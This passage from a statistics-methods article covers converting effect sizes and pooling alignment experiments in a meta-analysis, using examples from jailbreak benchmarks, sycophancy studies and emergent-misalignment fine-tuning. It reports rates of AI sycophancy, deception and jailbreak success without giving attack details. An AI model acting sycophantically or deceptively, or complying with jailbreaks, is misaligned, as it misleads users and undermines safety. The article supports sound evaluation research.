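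The coefficient also has a unit problem. It is 0.0684 in the abstract and 0.684 elsewhere, and the paper attributes the difference to measuring the share of prompted agents from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 100. That change would make the coefficient 100 times larger, but the two values differ by a factor of 10. They would be consistent if 0.0684 were the effect per agent and 0.684 the effect of going from none to all ten.

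The earlier English result directly compares an intervention with its baseline. The index averaged −1.218 when all ten agents received the prompt and 1.270 when none did, for a Hedges' g of −1.844. This g uses the standard deviation across 15 runs in one language, whereas the 2.66 uses the spread of average changes across languages. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether language mattered more than the intervention.

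### From a win rate to d

A win rate can be converted to d if the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both models. The difference in quality between two independent replies then has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single reply. Ben-Shachar, Makowski and Lüdecke, in *d_to_common_language*, the manual page for an R function, give the resulting formula:

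probability of superiority = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For a win rate of 60 percent, d/√2 must be 0.253, so d is 0.36. The formula also matches Ruscio and Gera's figures for the heights of American men and women, where d is 2.00 and a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92 percent of the time.

However, a judge usually compares replies to the same prompt, and these are not independent. If their quality has a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

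d = √[2(1−r)] × Φ⁻¹(win rate)

A win rate of 60 percent then corresponds to a d of 0.36 if r is 0, but only 0.18 if r is 0.75. In the judge study, where r is 0.92, the changed model would win 94 percent of comparisons on the same prompt if the judge always preferred the higher-scoring reply. The model would win 66 percent if each comparison used replies to two randomly chosen prompts. Converting the 94 percent without allowing for the correlation would give a d of 2.1 instead of 0.60.

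The normal formula for converting a win rate to d doesn't hold when there are ties. Suppose a judge picks the more sycophantic of two replies, rating each only as sycophantic or not, and a tie counts as half a win. The win rate is then 50 percent plus half the percentage-point change in the rate of sycophantic replies. The rate study's rise from 10 to 30 percent would give a win rate of 60 percent, which the normal formula converts to a d of 0.36. Converting the two rates directly gave 0.74.

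The odds of winning compare wins with losses, while an odds ratio compares the odds of a behavior in two groups, so treating the log-odds of winning as a log odds ratio is also a mistake. For a 60 percent win rate, which has log-odds of 0.41, multiplying by 0.5513 would give an incorrect d of 0.22.

When individual scores are available, calculating the probability of superiority directly is safer than deriving it from Cohen's d. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, tested both measures on simulated data with varying skew and spread. They found that d remained accurate as a measure of the difference in means, but the probability of superiority derived from it was often substantially biased, particularly when the distributions were skewed or had unequal spreads.

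### Which units convert

The matrix below covers effects that a study reports only as averages over varied prompts. "Exact" means the conversion needs just one more published figure, either the baseline rate or the relevant standard deviation. "Assumes" means it also needs an assumption, such as the shape of a distribution, the spread of baselines across prompts or how a judge chooses between replies. "No" means the units come from separate measurements and no general formula converts one to the other.

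| | Log-probability per token | Percentage points | Log odds ratio of a rate | d or g | Win rate | Judge's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | No | Assumes | Assumes | Exact | No | No |
| Log-probability per token | – | No | No | Exact | No | No |
| Percentage points | – | – | Exact | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes |
| Log odds ratio of a rate | – | – | – | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes |
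| d or g | – | – | – | – | Assumes | Exact |
| Win rate | – | – | – | – | – | Assumes |

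## What can a meta-analysis of alignment experiments pool?

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate, can pool alignment experiments that share a unit and measure nearly the same thing. Few published results meet both conditions. Those that do often rely on the same models, prompts and judges, so ten papers may provide little more evidence than two. Reanalyzing individual model responses solves more of these problems than averaging published summaries.

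### Fixed-effect and random-effects pooling

A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only because of sampling error. It weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the study's standard error. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effects also differ, with a between-study variance of τ², and weights each study by 1/(SE² + τ²).

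Suppose three independent studies test the same kind of steering on different models.

| Study | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 67% | 35% |
| B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 17% | 33% |
| C | 1.60 | 0.20 | 17% | 33% |

The fixed-effect average is 0.70, with a 95 percent interval from 0.54 to 0.86. Study A dominates because it is the most precise. To check whether sampling error alone could explain the spread, researchers calculate

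Q = Σ w·(effect − average)² = 100·0.3² + 25·0.3² + 25·0.9² = 31.5

where w is the fixed-effect weight, 1/SE². If k studies shared one true effect, Q would average k − 1, which is 2 here. I² is the share of Q above that value:

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q = 29.5/31.5 = 94 percent

The same excess gives an estimate of the between-study variance:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 29.5/75 = 0.39

Adding this variance to each study's own gives a random-effects average of 0.99, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.72. If true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.63 (the square root of τ²), the intervention would backfire in about 6 percent of settings, even though the interval for the average excludes zero. The 6 percent estimate is rough because three studies are too few to estimate τ² well.

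I² is often misread as the size of the differences between studies. Suppose three studies find log odds ratios of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, each with a standard error of 0.02. I² is 84 percent, although the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is only 0.05. Standard errors this small require over 20,000 independent replies per condition, which is feasible with a language model but rare in trials on people. Alignment meta-analyses should therefore report τ alongside I², because τ is in the same unit as the effect.

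### One unit, different estimands

Results converted to the same unit can be averaged, but they may still estimate different quantities. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages with little training data. The average attack success rate was 96.0 percent when they counted successes by matching keywords and 2.7 percent when a model judged the replies. The average of these two figures, 49 percent, doesn't describe how often the attacks worked under either scoring method.

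Even when studies share a success rule, similar rates can hide different behaviors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the usual small set of questions could differ greatly in which behaviors had changed. A pooled rate would estimate how often such models give misaligned answers to those questions, but not how often they show a particular behavior such as deception.

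Studies of the same named behavior may not be suitable for pooling, because they may define it differently. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identify five main ways researchers have defined sycophancy for measurement. A meta-analyst could pool studies within each definition and compare the five averages, but a single average across all the studies would depend on how many papers used each definition.

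*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports two outcomes that diverge in the same models. Models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data had misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent. On ten fixed pairs of answers, their average shifts in log-likelihood toward the misaligned answer were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290. The finance model's misalignment rate is well above the other two, but its log-likelihood shift is only slightly larger. Dividing both measures by a standard deviation would give them the same unit but would not remove this disagreement.

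### A precedent from research on persuasion

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that compared how well language models and humans persuade people. They searched five databases for papers published after December 2022, with a cutoff of May 22, 2025, and found 199 records, or 112 after removing duplicates. They excluded 63 based on titles and abstracts, 38 because the design was unsuitable, and four because the papers lacked the necessary statistics and their authors didn't supply enough when asked. The remaining seven studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons.

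The outcomes included attitudes, support for policies, intentions and compliance. Nine comparisons used 5-point scales, two used 101-point scales and one used a yes-or-no outcome. None of the studies reported a standardized effect, so Hölbling and colleagues calculated Cohen's d from means, standard deviations, sample sizes or test statistics, then corrected it to get Hedges' g. When a study had several outcomes, they chose the one closest to an actual change in belief or behavior.

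Their random-effects average was a g of 0.02 in favor of the language models, with a 95 percent interval from −0.048 to 0.093. I² was 76 percent. These figures imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so a real advantage of 0.2 for either side would not be unusual. The average covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for current ones.

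The checks for publication bias gave mixed results. Egger's test, which looks for a link between a study's precision and its result, suggested possible bias (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill estimated that no studies were missing. The average remained non-significant whichever comparison was left out. Hölbling and colleagues think the Egger result reflects the small number of studies and their varied results, including one small study with a large effect.

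The researchers also tried to explain the variation. The model used, the type of conversation and the topic had no significant effect when tested separately, but together they explained 82 percent of the between-study variance. The combined analysis fitted six coefficients to 12 results. The coefficient for GPT-3 models relative to GPT-4 models was −0.06 when tested alone and +0.22 there. As they warn, the combined analysis may be fitting noise.

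The study shows that researchers can pool results from different scales if papers report means, standard deviations and sample sizes. Missing statistics ruled out four of the 11 studies that had passed the other checks.

### When the subject is a model

Two persuasion studies usually recruit different people, but two steering studies may both test the same subject, such as Llama 2 7B Chat. Collecting more replies from that model improves the estimate for it without adding information about other models.

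*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports how adding synthetic earlier interactions to the prompt changed agreement sycophancy in five models. The regression coefficients were −0.088 for GPT 5.1, −0.006 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.053 for GPT 4.1 Mini, 0.092 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.152 for Llama 4 Scout. Four of the five differed clearly from zero. If each model counts as one study, the random-effects average is 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.11 and an I² of 98 percent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about most of these models individually and weak evidence about the average effect on models in general. (The calculation treats the five results as independent, although the models were tested with data from many of the same participants.)

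Fine-tuning results vary similarly. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. An average over the 12 would depend mostly on how many large models the researchers included.

Before pooling standardized effects, a meta-analyst has to choose one type of standard deviation, such as the standard deviation across prompts, and use it to recalculate every study's effect.

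### What alignment papers pool now

No formal meta-analysis from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover the effects of steering, jailbreaking, fine-tuning or interventions on sycophancy. The closest precedents concern other outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), for instance, pools Hedges' g for students' learning and development. Alignment researchers do combine results from several models within a single paper, using various units.

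*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Cohen's h to compare sycophancy rates between conditions. The six models tested had values from 0.18 to 0.30, but the pooled value was 0.31. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the researchers presumably combined all the answers before calculating h. The interval printed beside the pooled value, 8.4 to 17.2 percent, is apparently for the change in percentage points. A meta-analyst who used it as the interval for h would get the wrong standard error.

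*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of whether agreeable personas make models more sycophantic, reports an average Cohen's d of 0.757 across only the nine of 13 models with significant positive results. If the other four averaged zero, the mean over all 13 would be 0.52. The actual mean may be lower, because three of the four showed negative relationships and the fourth was sycophantic in every case, whatever the persona. Averaging only significant results inflates the estimate in the same way as publication bias, and a meta-analysis that used 0.757 without correction would repeat the error.

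*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) averages percentage increases over the unsteered score across models, rather than the judge scores themselves, because the models' unsteered scores differ. On its emotion test, for example, the unsteered score was 16.5 for Llama and 23.2 for Gemma. But a rise of 10 points would then count as 61 percent for Llama and 43 percent for Gemma. Percentage increases are also meaningful only if the judge's zero is a true zero.

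### Shared models, prompts and judges

Standard meta-analysis assumes that studies make independent errors, but alignment studies share too much for that assumption to hold. Some overlaps are easy to miss. For example, two works with almost the same title, one by Braun and one by Braun and colleagues, both use Llama 2 7B Chat, 36 datasets and 250 training examples per steering vector. Treating them as separate studies would count much of the same evidence twice.

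Studies also share prompt sets. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a fine-tuning study, measures attack success on AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which many other papers also use. If AdvBench contains requests that are unusually easy to refuse, this will affect the results of every study that uses it.

Judges are another shared source of error. *ACTR* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, uses GPT-4o as its judge and describes this as established practice. *SoK* (2025) also uses GPT-4o for tests that alter a model's tokens and layers. If one judge overstated a safeguard's benefit by 5 percentage points in every study, the average of 20 studies would also be 5 points too high. Its interval would be narrow, and I² would not reveal the error, because I² measures differences between studies and the error would be the same in all of them.

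By the earlier formula for groups of similar prompts, ten equally precise studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent studies. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) accounts for part of this dependence with a three-level model, in which results vary within studies and study averages vary around an overall mean, but it still assumes that different studies are independent. An alignment meta-analysis would need additional terms for the model, prompt set and judge, because each can appear in many papers.

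Researchers also report the best of many settings. Suppose a steering vector has no effect, and a team tests it at ten combinations of layer and multiplier. If the ten estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the best one will show a gain of 4.6 points on average. If every team reports only its best result, pooling makes the spurious gain look more certain. Egger's test may miss this bias because the selection happens within each study.

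*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting how far the success rate of an attack's best configuration exceeds the average across configurations, and the share of prompts that at least one configuration breaks. With those figures, a meta-analyst could pool typical and best performance separately. For steering, the simplest safeguard is to choose the layer and multiplier using one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

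### Clustered errors and multilevel models

Dependence within a study needs attention before anyone pools its result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups:

SE = (1/n) · √[ Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))² ]

Here n is the total number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so the standard error increases when scores in a cluster deviate in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Its 9,622 questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

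Repeated replies to the same prompt may not be independent, so counting each one separately can understate the standard error. In the study of medical, finance and sports fine-tunes, the medical model's rate of 26.8 percent comes from 1,344 replies, eight to each of 168 prompts. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points if all the replies are independent and 3.4 points if all eight replies to a prompt always agree. The true value is probably between the two, and calculating it requires the results for each prompt.

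Pairing often works in the opposite direction and makes the estimate more precise. When both conditions use the same prompts, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE_diff = √(SE₁² + SE₀² − 2·r·SE₁·SE₀)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With errors of 3 points in each condition and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.2 to 3.0 points. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, states that its tests treat prompts as independent and unpaired. That disclosure is useful, because a meta-analyst needs to know what a published standard error includes.

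A multilevel model handles several kinds of dependence at once. For a yes-or-no behavior, it could take this form:

log-odds = α + u_prompt + u_model + u_judge + (β + b_prompt + b_model + b_judge)·T

T is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the intervention, and β is the average effect in log-odds. The u terms allow prompts, models and judges to have different baselines, while the b terms allow the effect to differ. The regression estimates each b partly from that prompt's or model's data and partly from data on the other prompts or models. This partial pooling pulls an extreme result based on 20 replies closer to the average than it would the same result based on 2,000.

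*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for Bayesian multilevel models, built at the UK's AI Security Institute. A Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution of plausible values and updates it with the data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47 percent of 1,257 coding problems and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning problems. The average over all problems is 78 percent, close to the reasoning score because most of the problems were reasoning problems. The multilevel estimate falls roughly midway between the two scores because it treats coding and reasoning as two examples from a wider population of domains. With only two domains, its uncertainty depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

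In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent when one model's interval lies inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a test with very few prompts can produce an interval wide enough to contain almost any other model's. To show that an intervention has no important effect, researchers need to choose the smallest effect that would matter and check that the interval for the difference excludes effects of that size or larger.

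The choice of model also depends on the estimand. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. A claim that steering reduces sycophancy in general should include this added uncertainty, but a comparison of two steering vectors on one published test may not need to.

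No statistical model can estimate how much results vary with a factor that the experiment held constant. If a model was trained only once, even ten thousand of its replies can't show how much a second training run would differ. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run fine-tuning experiments once because of the cost. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model once per dataset.

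### Published summaries or individual responses?

A meta-analyst can combine the papers' averages, or obtain all the responses and fit one model to them. The second approach takes more work but lets the analyst answer more questions.

| Task | With published summaries | With item-level data |
|---|---|---|
| Average compatible effects | Yes, if papers report standard errors | Yes |
| Pair replies to the same prompt | Only if papers report the correlation or paired errors | Yes |
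| Convert average logit differences to rates | Only with assumptions | Yes, if the data include answer probabilities |
| Apply another judge cutoff | No | Yes, if the data include scores |
| Use another judge | No | Yes, if the data include reply texts |
| Correct for choosing the best layer | Rarely | Only if the data cover every layer tested |

With item-level data, a meta-analysis can also count the prompts on which steering moved the model's behavior in the wrong direction, which it can't do from average effects alone. In the experiments by Braun and colleagues, these prompts made up between 29 and 43 percent of samples, depending on the type of steering prompt.

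*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark result should come with item-level data. To show that this is practical, the paper presents more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in one format, which keeps the exact input and model settings with each response. Releasing everything may be unwise for jailbreak studies, because the replies can contain dangerous instructions. Researchers could instead publish scores and coded prompt identifiers, and share the text under controlled access.

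Reanalyzing an LLM judge's scores doesn't make the judge accurate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores and offers software that corrects the intervals. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework that estimates a judge's reliability in the same analysis as the main result. Estimating both together is better than correcting the pooled average afterward, because the estimated effect then reflects the uncertainty about the judge.

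### Log-odds or percentage points?

Log-odds are the better default for fitting a model to yes-or-no outcomes, because small steering effects are roughly additive on that scale and predicted rates always stay between 0% and 100%. Deployment decisions, however, depend on how many more or fewer harmful replies people will receive.

Suppose a meta-analysis finds that a safeguard has a log odds ratio of −1. At a baseline of 50 percent, the rate of harmful replies falls to 27 percent, so the safeguard prevents 231 harmful replies per 1,000 attempts. At a baseline of 1 percent, the rate falls to 0.37 percent, and the safeguard prevents about six per 1,000. Averaging the two changes gives a fall of about 12 percentage points, which is impossible for a system that starts at 1 percent.

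Domingues and colleagues use a third unit, the change adjusted for headroom, which is how far a rate can still move. The table shows a simple version, which divides a rise by the distance from the baseline to 100 percent.

| Change in behavior rate | Percentage points | Log odds ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | +20 | 1.35 | 22% |
| 60% to 80% | +20 | 0.98 | 50% |

Two effects can be equal in percentage points while the first is larger in log-odds and the second is larger as a share of headroom. A meta-analyst should therefore choose the unit before seeing which gives the strongest result.

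Effects measured in log-odds can still differ across settings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares unsafe-response rates with and without attacks. Under attack, the rate rose from 5.21 to 14.78 percent for child sexual exploitation (log odds ratio 1.15) but fell from 20.31 to 17.67 percent for sexual content (log odds ratio −0.17). A single pooled effect, whether in percentage points or log-odds, would misrepresent both categories, so the separate results are more useful.

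The best approach is to fit the model in log-odds and report the results in percentage points. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did something similar for human participants. It fitted a multilevel model of success and failure, simulated results for every participant and task, and calculated risk ratios from the simulations. An alignment team could simulate replies to the prompts it expects after release, average the predicted rates with and without the intervention, and report the difference. This avoids applying an effect estimated within individual prompts directly to an average rate. If the team doesn't know the baseline rate in deployment, it should report results for several plausible baselines.

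### A minimum reporting list

A paper can make later pooling possible by reporting:

- The level in both conditions, as well as the change.
- The outcome for every prompt and sample, with identifiers that match the two conditions.
- The variance and its source, such as prompts, repeated replies, models or training runs, with the number of each.
- The dose. For steering, this includes the multiplier, vector length, layer and token positions. For fine-tuning, it includes the data, number of passes and learning rate. The paper should also list the settings tried and state which prompts the researchers used to choose among them.
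- The judge's name, exact version and instructions, with its error rates in each condition if known. Lyu and Thompson's standard covers judge scores in more detail.
- The cutoff for counting a behavior, and the treatment of refusals, incoherent replies and ties.
- The aggregation rule, including the number of attempts per prompt and how they become one result.
- The decoding settings, including temperature, any limits on which tokens the model may sample, and the maximum reply length.
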